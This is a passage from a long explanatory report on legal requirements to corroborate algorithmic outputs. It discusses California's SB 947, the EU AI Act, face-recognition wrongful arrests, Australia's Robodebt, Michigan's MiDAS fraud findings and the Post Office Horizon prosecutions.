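| EU, after SCHUFA | The score is the decision if the employee nearly always follows it | The flag is probably not the decision, since most flags lead to no visit |
| Italy | The employee may refute the score but has nothing to refute it with | Satisfied, because the caseworker could have found a reason not to go |
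| Wisconsin | Not satisfied, because no other factor supports the result | Satisfied only if a score may tip the balance |
| United Kingdom | Probably not satisfied if the employee routinely accepts the score | Probably satisfied |

The European Commission proposed a change to Article 22 in November 2025, as part of a package of amendments to EU digital law. The proposal is separate from the AI Act amendments that have been in force since July 2026, and it needs approval from the European Parliament and the member states' governments. It would replace the right not to be subject to a fully automated decision with a list of situations in which an organisation may make one. It would also specify that such a decision can be necessary for a contract even if a person could have made it.

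At present, someone who challenges an automatic refusal can argue that the lender didn't need to automate it, because its staff could have read the application. The proposal would remove that argument. It would not define how strongly a lender must draw on a score before the score counts as the decision, but the answer would matter less to lenders because more of them could rely on the exception for contracts.

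## Rules that require corroboration, and arrests on face matches

If a rule requires only a human reviewer, an employer or a police force can comply by giving someone the score to approve. Some newer rules also require corroboration, meaning support from something that could have contradicted the output. These rules differ in what they accept as support, and rereading the algorithm's own data is much easier than finding new evidence.

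### California's rule on dismissals

On 30 September 2026, California's governor signed SB 947, the No Robo Bosses Act, which takes effect on 1 July 2027. It covers systems that use AI, statistics or data analytics to produce a score, classification or recommendation. The final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026), forbids employers from relying solely on such a system when they discipline or dismiss someone. An employer that "primarily relies" on an output must have a person corroborate the decision. If that person cannot corroborate the output, or finds it inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, the employer may not use it.

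Accounts of the law differ on what the reviewer must consult. California Hospital Association's *Bill Tracker* (2026) lists a requirement of "human review and corroborating evidence", which suggests that the employer must find new evidence. CBS News' *Newsom signs laws protecting California workers from AI risks* mentions only a ban on relying on AI to decide to fire someone. Under the statute, the reviewer may use the data behind the output "or" other supporting information, such as a supervisor's evaluation, the employee's work or an interview with a witness, so an employer can comply without any evidence beyond that data. A lawyers' summary in National Law Review (2026) describes the duty as corroborating the decision "using the same information as the ADS" (automated decision system).

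Suppose a warehouse uses software that flags slow packers based on when they scan parcels. It flags a packer for long gaps between scans, and a reviewer opens the log and confirms the gaps. This check would expose a mistake in the software's arithmetic. It wouldn't reveal that the packer's scanner was broken, or that a supervisor had sent the packer to train a new colleague, because the log would show the same gaps if the packer had been working slowly. The reviewer could have quickly learned the reason by asking the supervisor.

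A real dismissal illustrates the same problem. In its April analysis of the bill, the California Senate Committee on Labor, Public Employment and Retirement (2026) retells a BBC story about a Mr Diallo, whose entry pass stopped working. The company's systems then locked him out, and he had to leave the building under escort. The company took three weeks to discover that his manager, whom it had recently laid off, had not renewed his contract in a new computer system. A reviewer who checked the system's data would have found no renewed contract and confirmed the dismissal, but a call to the former manager might have stopped it. The software may only have applied a fixed rule, in which case SB 947 might not cover it.

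An earlier version of the bill would have required that call or something like it. The March 2026 text required a human reviewer to conduct an "independent investigation" and compile supporting information whenever an employer used an output to assist in such a decision. When the bill passed the Senate, Sen. Jerry McNerney's office still promised "independent verification" in *CA Senate Approves No Robo Bosses Act of 2026* (2026). By the final vote, the office promised only "verification" in *Legislature Approves No Robo Bosses Act of 2026* (2026).

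The weaker requirement is reasonable where software applies a rule to recorded facts, as it did with the Italian teachers' points. If software flags an employee for missing ten shifts, checking the attendance record may be most of the verification needed. But if it predicts that an employee is likely to steal, the data behind the prediction may contain nothing about a theft.

The statute expressly accepts a check of the underlying data, so a worker whose employer checked nothing else would find it hard to argue that the employer relied solely on the system. The worker would have a better chance disputing the word "primarily", which the statute doesn't define. Once someone has shown in a legal proceeding that the employer used a system for the decision, the employer must prove that it did not primarily rely on the output or that it followed the rules. Employers therefore have a reason to record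 what their reviewers consulted. The civil penalty is only $500 per violation, although public prosecutors can also seek punitive damages.

The law also leaves out most decisions about workers. According to a second summary in National Law Review (2026), the governor in 2025 vetoed a broader bill that would have covered hiring, promotion and work assignments. Under SB 947, an employer may still reject a job applicant on a score alone, unless another law prevents it.

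### The AI Act's rules on predictions and identifications

The European Union's AI Act has several rules against relying on an algorithm's output alone. Some concern remote biometric identification, which means recognising people from a distance, for example by comparing faces on camera with those in a database.

| Rule in the AI Act | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Nobody may use AI to assess a person's risk of committing a crime based solely on profiling or personality traits (Article 5) | 2 February 2025 |
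| Police may not take a decision that harms someone's legal position solely on a live identification in a public place (Article 5) | 2 February 2025 |
| The same limit holds for police searches with recorded images (Article 26) | 2 December 2027 |
| Nobody may act on a remote identification until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it (Article 14) | 2 December 2027 |

The rules with the later date were due to apply from August 2026, but National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that amendments in force since July postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems.

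The ban on crime prediction doesn't cover software that supports a human assessment of someone's involvement in a crime, provided that the assessment already rests on objective and verifiable facts directly linked to criminal activity. Having a human make the assessment is therefore not enough. Police may not single out a man because software rates people of his age, address and debts as likely burglars. If a witness has seen him leaving a burgled house, the police may use software to help assess the case against him. This exception comes closer than Article 22 of the GDPR to requiring individualised evidence. It is less clear how the exception applies to a tool like COMPAS, because an old conviction is a verifiable fact linked to a crime, but not to the crime that the tool predicts.

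The rule about two people requires a second reviewer but no further evidence, since both may simply compare the same two photographs. If each reviewer wrongly accepts a fifth of false matches and their mistakes are independent, both will accept only one false match in 25. But a stranger who looks enough like the suspect to deceive one reviewer will probably deceive the other, so the real figure could be close to one in five. Working separately stops one reviewer from deferring to the other, but the same resemblance can still mislead both. EU or national law may also exempt police, migration, border and asylum authorities from this rule where it treats the requirement as disproportionate.

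The limits on police decisions require something besides the output but don't specify what. A force could comply by finding a fingerprint, or perhaps by asking a witness to confirm the match, which can be much weaker evidence.

### Coverage decisions and the patient's own record

American rules for Medicare Advantage plans, which are private plans that provide public health benefits mainly to older people, are more specific about what a decision must be based on. When a plan decides whether care is medically necessary, it must consider the patient's medical history, the physician's recommendations and the clinical notes. The federal agency responsible for Medicare explained in 2024 guidance that an algorithm does not comply if it decides coverage from a larger data set instead of these individual facts. A plan may use software to predict how long a patient will need nursing care after leaving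 hospital, but it must reassess the patient's condition before ending the care on the predicted date.

California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, similarly prohibits health insurers from letting an AI tool base a decision solely on a group data set. The tool must use the patient's own clinical history and circumstances, and only a licensed physician or another qualified health professional may deny care as medically unnecessary. These rules address Holm's complaint about group statistics more directly than a right to human review does. If most patients with a broken hip can go home after two weeks, that is a good reason to examine a patient in the second week, but not to send home someone who still can't stand.

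### How a face match becomes an arrest

Police face searches show what can go wrong when an agency forbids relying on a match alone but accepts weak evidence as corroboration. A search starts with a probe image of an unknown person, often a still from a security camera. Software turns the face into a numerical template, compares it with templates of stored photographs, such as mugshots, and returns the most similar faces. An officer chooses a candidate and may look for other evidence before asking a judge for an arrest warrant. In the United States, the judge must find probable cause, meaning reasonable grounds to believe that this person committed the crime. This is a much lower standard than proof at trial, and courts don't attach a percentage to it.

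The similarity score that accompanies a face match measures how alike two images are by the software's standards, but it is easily mistaken for the probability that they show the same person. In 2024 police in Florida arrested Robert Dillon after a search flagged him as a 93% match, according to WUWF's *AI facial recognition tool led to a Florida man's wrongful arrest* (2026). Estimating the probability that such a match is right also requires knowing how often images of different people score that high and how likely the culprit is to be in the database.

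Dillon points out in the complaint that if the culprit isn't in the database, every candidate is wrong. Suppose the database contains the culprit's photograph in 60% of searches, and the software ranks it first in 95% of those. The first candidate is then the culprit in 57% of searches. If the database contains the photograph in only 20% of searches, the figure drops to 19%, although the software is just as accurate. A larger database is more likely to contain the culprit, but also a stranger who closely resembles them.

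Error rates are also easy to misread. In Western Australia, a face-recognition system made about 905,000 scans and produced 209 alerts, of which 8 were wrong. Less than 0.001% of scans led to a false alert, but about 4% of alerts were wrong. The second rate is what matters to someone an officer stops because of an alert.

The first figure is useful to a passer-by who wonders how likely a false alert is. The second depends on the base rate, as it did for the county's flags. If a tenth as many of the people the system was looking for had walked past, it would have produced about 20 correct alerts and still about 8 false ones, so nearly 30% of its alerts would have been wrong. A force that moves the same cameras to a quieter place can't assume that 96% of alerts will be correct there too.

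People who worked with the facial recognition system at a casino in Reno, Nevada, disagreed about what share of its alerts were false. Biometric Update's *Reno PD liability in facial recognition arrest lawsuit comes down to training* reports that the security director put it at around 10%, while a former guard swore that up to half the alerts during his shifts were false. The guard described false matches with similarity scores of 100%, some between people who did not look alike. His account comes from a lawsuit and has not been tested at trial. If it is accurate, staff could not rely on a very high score to rule out a false match.

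### Looking again at the same face

In 2025 an officer in Fargo, North Dakota, followed up a face match by comparing photographs of the suspect with photographs of Angela Lipps. The officer did not check where she was at the time of the crime.

A comparison like this is much more useful for ruling out a candidate than for confirming a match. If the suspect has a different head shape, or lacks a scar that the candidate has had for years, the match is probably false. But because the software chose the candidate for looking like the suspect, even an innocent person at the top of the list will usually resemble the suspect to a human eye. An officer who compares the photographs and agrees with the software has mostly observed the same resemblance again.

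Evidence of where Lipps had been could have contradicted the match however much she looked like the suspect. Receipts, phone records and work rosters do not depend on a person's appearance, so they are unlikely to be wrong in the same cases as the software. An alibi check is therefore better corroboration than even a careful second look at the faces.

Officers must also be willing to give such evidence weight. The Reno system matched a customer, Jason Killinger, with a man the casino had banned. Killinger's driver's licence identified him as Killinger. The licence was independent of the face match and strongly contradicted it, but the arresting officer treated it as a sign of a further crime, suggesting that Killinger might have obtained it with help from an employee at the state's licensing department. A detective later watched body-camera footage of the banned man and saw that he was not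 Killinger. She found no evidence of the suggested conspiracy.

The casino settled with Killinger, who is still suing the city. His lawyers blame poor training. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and the Innocence Project argue in a brief supporting him that officers need to learn that a similarity score isn't a probability of identity. Such training might have made the officer more cautious, but an officer can take a valid licence seriously without understanding similarity scores.

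### Why a line-up built on a false match is tainted

Police often ask a witness to confirm a match by picking the suspect from a set of photographs. Normally this can be informative, because the witness saw the culprit and the police did not. But if the software has searched a large database for faces like the culprit's, an innocent candidate may look more like the culprit than anyone else in the line-up, and the witness may pick that person because of the same resemblance that produced the match.

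A witness's pick from a line-up is weaker evidence of guilt if face recognition software selected the suspect. Suppose a suspect is as likely to be guilty as innocent before the line-up, and witnesses pick a guilty suspect 60% of the time. If police found the suspect through an anonymous tip, an innocent suspect needn't resemble the culprit more than the others in the line-up do, and a witness might pick that person 10% of the time. A pick is then six times as likely if the suspect is guilty, and it raises the probability of guilt from 50% to 86%. If the software selected the suspect for resemblance to the culprit, a witness might pick an innocent suspect 40% of the time. A pick is then only 1.5 times as likely if the suspect is guilty, and it raises the probability of guilt to only 60%.

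| How police found the suspect | Witness picks a guilty suspect | Witness picks an innocent suspect | Probability of guilt after a pick |
|---|---|---|---|
| Through a tip unrelated to appearance | 60% | 10% | 86% |
| Through a search for similar faces | 60% | 40% | 60% |

The witness may be honest and equally sure in both cases, so an officer can't detect the problem by asking how confident the witness is. Police could fill the line-up with other people who look as much like the probe image as the suspect does. An innocent suspect would then stand out less, but witnesses would also find it harder to recognise a guilty one.

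In November 2023 a man tried to lure a girl out of a McDonald's in Jacksonville Beach. The Jacksonville sheriff's office ran a picture from the restaurant's camera through a face-matching system that another county's sheriff maintained, and Dillon came up as a possible match. A restaurant employee then picked his photograph from a line-up. The police obtained a warrant based on the match and the employee's statement, and Dillon was arrested. In another Jacksonville case, involving a suspect called Richardson, the line-up also came after the match.

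The police had better evidence about Dillon, and most of it suggested that he was not the suspect. The suspect was supposedly a regular at the restaurant, but Dillon lived some 300 miles away in Fort Myers. When the police phoned him, he denied any involvement and described a scar that ran from his hairline to his nose. A search of number-plate readers found no sign of his car near the restaurant around the time of the incident. The ACLU's *First Amended Complaint* (2026) alleges that the officer knew these facts and deliberately left them out of the warrant application, along with the poor quality of the probe image. The Jacksonville sheriff's office declined to comment on these claims because the lawsuit is pending. Prosecutors have dropped the charges against Dillon.

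If the complaint is right, the judge who issued the warrant saw two pieces of evidence that seemed to support each other, but none of the evidence that could have distinguished Dillon from a man who looked like him. The employee's identification deserved some weight, but much less than the plate-reader data and the distance.

A Michigan case shows that a tainted line-up can still protect an officer from liability. In 2023 Detroit police arrested Porcha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant, for a carjacking after face recognition linked her to video from a petrol station and the victim picked her photograph from a line-up. In a brief in her lawsuit, the ACLU (2024) argued that a witness identification is inherently suggestive if it rests solely on a face search.

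The judge nevertheless dismissed her suit in August 2025. White, in *Woman wrongly accused of carjacking loses lawsuit against Detroit police*, reports that the judge found the arrest troubling but held that Woodruff's lawyer had not shown a lack of probable cause. The officer had not immediately known of evidence that would have ruled her out as an accomplice. Woodruff's lawyer planned to appeal. The judge had to decide whether Woodruff could hold one officer liable, so the ruling doesn't mean that the line-up was good evidence. But it may encourage police to hold line-ups even when they add little.

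Detroit changed its rules because of Woodruff's arrest and another case. Its police no longer arrest anyone solely on a face match, and they don't make arrests based on photo line-ups that a face search generated. Officers need evidence that does not depend on the suspect's resemblance to the probe image. This requirement is stricter than California's for dismissals, where rereading the system's data can be enough.

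In 2024 Detroit also paid $300,000 to Robert Williams, whom police had wrongly accused of shoplifting after a face match. *The Face of Criminality* (Jones, 2026), a law review article, opens with his story. In January 2020, officers took him from his home in front of his family and held him overnight before showing him two images from a shop's camera. He said he was not the man in the images.

### The Kentucky ruling

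In November 2026 a federal judge in Kentucky considered an arrest that police allegedly made without corroborating it beyond looking at the photographs. In August 2024 a man had tried to cash a suspicious cheque at a bank in the town of Florence. The teller thought his Texas driving licence was fake, and he left without the money. The bank's camera had a clear view of his face. Diario Judicial's *Que el algoritmo no te mande en cana*, an Argentine legal news report on the judge's opinion, describes what followed.

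Detective Ryan Kilmer put a still from the video through a face-recognition system, which returned a mugshot of Alain Vizcay Osorio and a picture from a Facebook profile under a different name. It is unclear from the record why Kilmer concluded that the profile was Osorio's. In the court file's images, Osorio and the suspect are both black men with facial hair, but their heads, features, haircuts and complexions differ. Kilmer wrote in his sworn complaint that he had found the mugshot with investigative tools, compared it with the video and found that the men matched, but he didn't mention face recognition.

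Police in Florida arrested Osorio, who lived in Nebraska, in January 2025. The authorities sent him to Kentucky and held him there until he got bail on 24 January. A grand jury indicted him in March. Prosecutors dropped the case in May after he proved that he had been at work in Nebraska when the man was at the bank. By then, several people had acted on the identification, including the judge who issued the warrant and the members of the grand jury. The detective could have checked Osorio's whereabouts before asking for the warrant.

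Osorio sued Kilmer, who denies wrongdoing. Kilmer asked the court to reject the claims without hearing evidence, but Judge S. Chad Meredith refused. ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026), which draws on a Reuters report, quotes the judge as holding that the Constitution forbids arrests based on "nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI" that someone has committed a crime. Meredith also saw good reason to think the warrant would have been refused if Kilmer had fully explained how he identified Osorio.

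Kilmer relied on an earlier case in which an appeal court held that failing to verify information does not by itself make an arrest unlawful. Meredith distinguished that case because nobody in it claimed that the officer had misled a judge, and because the information came from an FBI file. He thought an officer could more readily trust information from the FBI than from AI.

American officials also have qualified immunity, which protects them from personal liability unless they broke a clearly established rule. Kilmer argued that no earlier decision had held that relying only on face recognition was unconstitutional. Meredith answered that established principles against unreliable evidence and misleading statements were enough, and that the violation would have been obvious even without them. He imagined a detective who walks down a street after a bank robbery and asks a Magic 8 Ball, a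 toy that gives random answers, about each passer-by. When the toy answers yes, the detective requests a warrant and says he used investigative tools. Any reasonable officer would know this isn't enough for a warrant.

Meredith's comparison understates the value of face recognition as evidence. A random answer has a likelihood ratio of 1, whereas good software is far more likely to match the right person than a randomly chosen stranger. Meredith acknowledged that the technology is probably more reliable than the toy. His comparison works better as a criticism of unquestioning trust. An officer can't determine how much a match is worth without knowing both how the software performs on such images and how likely the culprit is to be in the database, and a judge who doesn't know there was a match can't ask about either.

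Meredith had to assume that the facts Osorio alleged were true, and he did not find Kilmer liable. Evidence may show that the detective did more than the complaint suggests, and Kilmer could still obtain immunity later. The ruling doesn't determine how much corroboration is enough. The decisions are compatible because Woodruff's officer had a line-up and Kilmer apparently had no corroboration, even though such cases can begin with the same kind of false resemblance.

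Techdirt's *Ohio Judge* reports that a judge in an Ohio murder case held that a face match from Clearview AI, which police had used to obtain a warrant, did not amount to probable cause. The judge suppressed evidence against the defendant, Tolbert, and the order was on appeal in June 2026. According to Hoodline's *Cleveland Cops Go All In on Face Scans* (2026), the ACLU and other groups supporting the order argue that undisclosed matches can mislead judges about probable cause. If the order stands, prosecutors may be unable to use evidence that would have helped convict a murderer. Police could have protected both the suspect and the case by independently corroborating the match before the search.

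### The police case for using matches as leads

Police organisations mostly defend face recognition as a way of deciding whom to investigate. The Kentucky League of Cities (2025) says in its model policy that the technology improves criminal investigations and public safety, but that the process alone does not establish probable cause. The Kentucky Justice and Public Safety Cabinet also treats a match as an investigative lead in its own model policy, and lists uses such as identifying people who are dead, missing or too ill to give a name.

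The argument for using face matches as leads is strong. If a robbery has no other suspects, a candidate with a one-in-five chance of being the robber is well worth an hour of a detective's time. Four times out of five the detective will investigate the wrong person, but a discreet check of where that person was does them little harm. Arresting people on the same evidence would do much more harm, jailing four innocent people for each guilty one. Banning face searches altogether would prevent false matches but also lose the correct leads.

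It is hard to keep police from treating a lead as an identification. Jacksonville's sheriff, T.K. Waters, has said he would probably kick an officer out of his office for bringing him a face match as probable cause. News From The States found the remark in Dillon's lawsuit, in which Waters's office is a defendant because it ran the search. The arresting officers belonged to a different force, so the people who use a search result may not share the caution of those who run the search. Florence's police also had a policy that a match could not establish probable cause without further investigation. Judge Meredith treated this policy as a warning that Kilmer had allegedly ignored.

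A policy would be easier to enforce if it required officers to disclose the face recognition search in every warrant application and to name the evidence that did not depend on resemblance. The judge could then see whether a line-up was the only support for the match. This would add little work when police have already checked an alibi or found a fingerprint.

No one knows how often a lead turns into a wrongful arrest. In June 2026 the ACLU of Florida's *Florida Man Sues Police Over Wrongful Arrest* described Dillon as one of 15 people in the United States known to have been arrested after a false match. The count includes only cases that became public, and people may not learn that a search led to their arrest if the warrant application never mentioned face recognition. Calculating an error rate would also require the number of searches and arrests. Police forces could supply those figures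 by recording every search and what they later learned about each candidate they investigated, including those they cleared.

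## Debt and fraud findings made without other evidence

A welfare agency can often decide by itself that someone owes it money and then collect it, whereas a police officer with a face match usually has to ask a judge for a warrant. The Australian government and the state of Michigan made large numbers of such debt findings from income records, and Britain's Post Office prosecuted people who ran its branches over losses that only its accounting software had recorded. Courts and official reviews later re-examined the files, leaving a fairly full record of how reliable the output was without other evidence.

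### Robodebt and averaged income

Australian welfare payments can depend on a person's earnings in each fortnight, which claimants report as they go, but the tax office's figure covers the whole year. In 2015 the Department of Human Services began using tax data to recover overpayments from as early as the 2010–11 financial year. APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), an overview by Australia's financial regulator, explains that the scheme relied heavily on income averaging. The department divided a person's annual income by 26 and treated the result as their earnings in every fortnight. According to ANU Reporter's *Income averaging key source of mistaken robodebt debts*, the debts came from the difference between this average and what people had reported.

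Averaging a claimant's income over the year can produce a debt they don't owe. Suppose, for simplicity, that a benefit pays $600 a fortnight, less 50 cents for every dollar earned above $150. Someone earns $2,000 a fortnight for half the year, $26,000 in all, then loses the job and claims the benefit for the other 13 fortnights, correctly reporting no income. They receive $7,800 and owe nothing. Averaging treats the $26,000 as $1,000 a fortnight for the whole year. At that income the benefit would have been only $175, so the department calculates an overpayment of $425 in each of the 13 fortnights, a debt of $5,525.

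Two other people with the same annual income might really owe money. Like the first person, they claim for 13 fortnights and report no earnings.

| How the person earned $26,000 | True debt | Debt from averaging |
|---|---|---|
| $2,000 a fortnight for half the year, before claiming | $0 | $5,525 |
| $1,000 a fortnight all year | $5,525 | $5,525 |
| $2,000 a fortnight for half the year, while claiming | $7,800 | $5,525 |

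The calculation is right only for people with steady earnings, and the annual figure doesn't show who they are. A mismatch was a good reason to ask for payslips. Since the answer could put the debt anywhere from nothing to $7,800, asking would usually have been worth the cost. In The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense*, Professor Whiteford, who wrote an expert report on the scheme, points out that students are especially unlikely to have steady earnings, because the tax year and the academic year don't coincide.

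Deanna Amato challenged the method in court. Victoria Legal Aid, which ran her case, says the department replaced the fortnightly income she had reported with averaged tax data and claimed she owed $2,754. The department wrote to her old address, added a penalty when it did not hear from her, and seized her tax refund before she knew of the debt. According to a Guardian report copied in the AI Incident Database, the original debt was $2,900, and the government reduced it to $1.48 after she sued.

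In November 2019 the Federal Court made orders in Amato's favour. The Canberra Times' *Government loses robodebt case in Federal Court* quotes Justice Davies as finding "no probative material before the decision-maker" to support the assumption that she had earned her income equally across the fortnights. Without that assumption, nothing connected her annual income to a debt, so the conclusion that she owed one was "irrational, in the requisite legal sense", as Information Age's *Court finds robodebt unlawful* reports. The government also accepted that the 10% penalty and the seizure of her refund were unlawful.

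This objection is narrower than Holm's. The headcount in the prison yard makes Hank's guilt probable, whereas the department had nothing to show that Amato's earnings were steady. If the department had shown that 95% of people in her position earned steadily, the court might have had to decide whether a high probability was enough. The court did not address that question because the government conceded that the debt was unlawful and both sides agreed to the orders.

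The department had Amato's own fortnightly reports but set them aside in favour of an annual total, which could not show that they were wrong because it was consistent with almost any pattern of earnings.

Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* notes that numerous tribunal decisions had rejected income averaging while the robodebt scheme continued. Two weeks before Amato's case was due to be heard, the government undertook to stop raising debts that relied only on averaging, according to Victoria Legal Aid's *Two weeks before legal challenge Australian Government rewinds robo-debt* (2019). By then it had raised $1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people, figures given in Mortgage Business' *Royal commission finds robodebt scheme cruel and crude*.

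The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, an example of Australia's most powerful form of public inquiry, reported in July 2023. It found that averaging, as the department used it, did not produce accurate results. In a preface reproduced in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), the commission's head, Catherine Holmes, described averaging "without other evidence" as patently unreliable. Prime Minister Albanese, in *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, quoted the commission's verdict that the scheme was "neither fair nor legal". The commission also heard from mothers whose children had died by suicide after receiving debt notices.

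People affected by the scheme sought compensation through a class action, *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia* (2020). The Federal Court ordered the government to disclose documents, and the government later settled.

### Michigan's fraud findings

Michigan's unemployment agency also averaged wages, but it accused people of fraud. Between October 2013 and August 2015, it used a $47 million system called MiDAS to identify fraud and set penalties. Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reports that the system flagged 53,633 cases. Government Technology's *Michigan Integrated Data Automated System Experiences 93 Percent Error Rate*, reprinted from the Detroit Free Press, describes records suggesting that MiDAS often lacked information it needed for a finding because of a fault in importing data.

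In many cases the agency averaged a person's wages over a whole quarter. Suppose someone earns $1,300 a week for five weeks, loses the job and claims benefits for the remaining eight weeks of the quarter. The average is $500 a week, so the claimant appears to have worked all quarter and hidden wages in each of the eight weeks. Even a real discrepancy would not have shown whether the person had lied or made a mistake.

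The state later reviewed the findings, starting with those the computer had made alone. Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at false unemployment claims* (2017) gives the exact counts for that group. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) gives figures for about half of the roughly 28,000 cases with some staff involvement.

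| | Computer alone | Some staff involvement |
|---|---|---|
| Findings reviewed | 22,427 | 14,454 |
| Findings reversed | 20,965 | 6,872 |
| Reversal rate | 93% | 47.5% |

(The Associated Press (2017) gave the second rate as about 44%, but the agency's own counts produce 47.5%.)

Cases were not assigned to staff at random, so staff review may not explain why the error rate was half as high in the cases they handled. If staff mostly handled cases in which the claimant had replied or the evidence was stronger, their findings would have held up better even if they had approved everything the computer produced.

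The agency attributed 72% of the reversals in the group with staff involvement, or about 4,950 findings, to averaged quarterly wages. It reversed only about 20% of the remaining findings in that group. Staff who accepted the average had no better evidence of when a claimant had worked than the software used, much like the bank employee who sees only a credit score. A weekly breakdown from the employer would have been better evidence.

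Another 15% of the reversals came after the agency reached the claimant and learned something new, and 7.5% were based on information that arrived after the original decision. In 5%, there had been no overpayment, so there could have been no fraud.

A reversal doesn't prove that the claimant was honest. The US Department of Labor had disallowed using averaged wages to show that someone worked while claiming benefits, so Michigan reversed findings based on them unless the employer supplied weekly figures, and employers were often slow to cooperate. Some claimants may have hidden wages that nobody could now prove. The reversal rates therefore show how many findings lacked adequate support, which is what matters for a penalty, but set only an upper limit on how many people the agency wrongly accused in the cases it reviewed.

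Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency stopped letting the computer decide fraud cases in August 2015. Its *Unemployment Insurance Agency reaches agreement in suit over computer-determined fraud cases* (2017) describes a court settlement that made the resulting reforms binding. By August 2017, the agency had reviewed more than 62,000 fraud findings that people had not appealed. WKAR's *Michigan Reverses 70 Percent of Fraud Cases, To Refund $21M* (2017) reports that the agency reversed about 44,000 of them and was refunding $20.8 million.

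### Money that only Horizon showed to be missing

The British Post Office relied on computer output in criminal trials, where the prosecution must prove guilt to a much higher standard. From 2000, the sub-postmasters who run its branches had to use Horizon, an accounting system from Fujitsu. Horizon recorded each branch's transactions and calculated how much cash and stock should be there. If there was less, the Post Office made the sub-postmaster pay the difference, and sub-postmasters could not dispute the figure in the software.

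The prosecutions mostly began when auditors visited a branch and found a shortfall. Counting the notes establishes only how much money is in the branch, so an audit does not independently confirm a loss. If Horizon's balance for the branch is £30,000 and the auditor counts £20,000, then £10,000 is missing only if Horizon's balance is correct.

The Court of Appeal's *Hamilton & Others v Post Office Ltd* (2021) drew on the findings of Mr Justice Fraser, who had tried a civil claim by hundreds of sub-postmasters. He identified 25 bugs that could have affected branch accounts and found that 22 of them demonstrably had, with lasting effect. He also found that Fujitsu could change a branch's records without the sub-postmaster's knowledge, and that a transaction Fujitsu inserted would look like the sub-postmaster's own.

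As with the face alerts in Western Australia, a low overall error rate would not have made a shortfall trustworthy. Suppose that in one month a bug creates a false shortfall at 20 of 10,000 branches and staff at 10 others steal money. Horizon's figures would be correct at 99.8% of branches, but 20 of the 30 shortfalls would be false.

The Post Office had access to better evidence. Fujitsu kept a log of every keystroke, but the Post Office's contract limited how many requests for this data it could make each year, and in one case staff objected to the cost of obtaining it. At another branch, engineers saw phantom transactions themselves in 2001, yet Fujitsu blamed the operator.

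Another useful check was whether the shortfalls continued after somebody else took over. After the Post Office removed Margery Williams from her branch in Wales, her temporary replacement also had trouble balancing the accounts and complained by email. If Williams's dishonesty had caused the shortfalls, they should have stopped when she left. The emails do not appear to have reached her lawyers.

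The output could also lead people to create evidence against themselves. A sub-postmaster could not start a new accounting period without declaring the accounts complete, and some who couldn't pay for a shortfall entered false cash figures to hide it. The false entries were often easy to prove, but they didn't show that any money had gone missing. Josephine Hamilton pleaded guilty to 14 counts of false accounting after a shortage of £36,644.89. The Post Office's investigator had reported finding no evidence of theft, but the Post Office refused to accept a plea that blamed the computer and kept a theft charge open until she repaid the money.

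### Which convictions depended on Horizon

In *Hamilton*, 42 people asked the Court of Appeal to quash their convictions. The court classed 39 of the appeals as "Horizon cases", in which the reliability of Horizon's data was essential to the prosecution and there was no independent evidence of an actual shortfall. If the data were unreliable, these prosecutions had no basis. The court quashed the convictions in all 39 cases. It held that the trials were unfair, as the Post Office had conceded, and that the prosecutions were also an affront to the court's conscience, which the Post Office had accepted in only four cases.

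The other three appeals failed because the prosecution had evidence that a fault in Horizon could not explain.

| Appellant | Allegation | Evidence that did not depend on Horizon being right |
|---|---|---|
| Wendy Cousins | She cashed customers' benefit cheques a second time and kept the money | Date stamps on the cheques, and customers' accounts of when they usually cashed them |
| Stanley Fell | He falsified accounts to hide £19,583 that he had taken | His own statements that he used the money to pay his shop's bills |
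| Neelam Hussain | She stole £83,000 and hid the loss in a fictitious account | A cheque for £85,000 that she forged during the audit, and her later acceptance that she had made the transfers |

Horizon's records were part of the file in all three cases. In Cousins's case, for example, the investigator compared Horizon's transaction logs with the paper cheques. The court asked whether each case depended on the records being reliable, so Horizon's output could contribute to the case without making the conviction unsafe. The court also considered that if a bug had made Horizon record payments that Cousins never made, the till would have had a surplus, and nobody had reported one.

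An admission did not automatically count as independent evidence. David Yates had admitted theft, but the Post Office accepted that most of the alleged loss of £356,541.35 was an accumulated shortfall that no one had investigated, and the court quashed his conviction. Fell gave a more specific explanation, that a contract with a wholesaler obliged him to buy £2,000 of stock a week, which he couldn't afford. Horizon could not have supplied that detail. Fell later claimed that he had also been covering unexplained losses, but he had not said so at the time, and the four discrepancies he had repaid came to only £1,110.87.

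The boundary between Horizon cases and others is slightly less clear than the results suggest, because the court examined it closely only where the parties disagreed. The Post Office conceded that Yates's was a Horizon case but not that Fell's was. If it had contested both, the court would have had to say more about how fully an admission must explain the missing money.

### The presumption that computers work

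English law made these prosecutions easier to bring. Until 2000, section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act required anyone relying on a computer's record to show that the computer had been working properly. According to the Ministry of Justice's *Use of computer evidence in court to be interrogated*, courts have since presumed that the computer was working properly unless there is evidence to the contrary. The Law Commission, which advises on law reform, had recommended the change, and the Post Office had argued for it.

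A defendant can rebut the presumption but needs evidence to do so. Solicitors Journal's *Post Office scandal exposes flaws in computer evidence law* reports lawyer Paul Marshall's criticism that the Law Commission wrongly believed most computer errors were visible to the operator. A sub-postmaster whose accounts failed to balance could see the discrepancy but not the bug that caused it. Fujitsu kept the lists of known errors, and the Court of Appeal knew of no case among the 42 prosecutions in which the Post Office had disclosed one.

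In January 2025 the Ministry of Justice asked for evidence on whether to change the presumption that computers work correctly. It worried that having to prove every device reliable would slow down trials, and suggested treating text messages differently from results that software generates. It also said the wrongful convictions came from deliberate failures to investigate and disclose, which a new presumption alone could not prevent. Josephine Hamilton said in Computer Weekly's *Government calls for expert views on computer evidence* that the prosecution should have to prove the computer was working. The presumption was still in force when Solicitors Journal wrote about it in the second half of 2025, after the consultation. By then Parliament had passed an Act to quash those of the more than 700 wrongful convictions that still stood.

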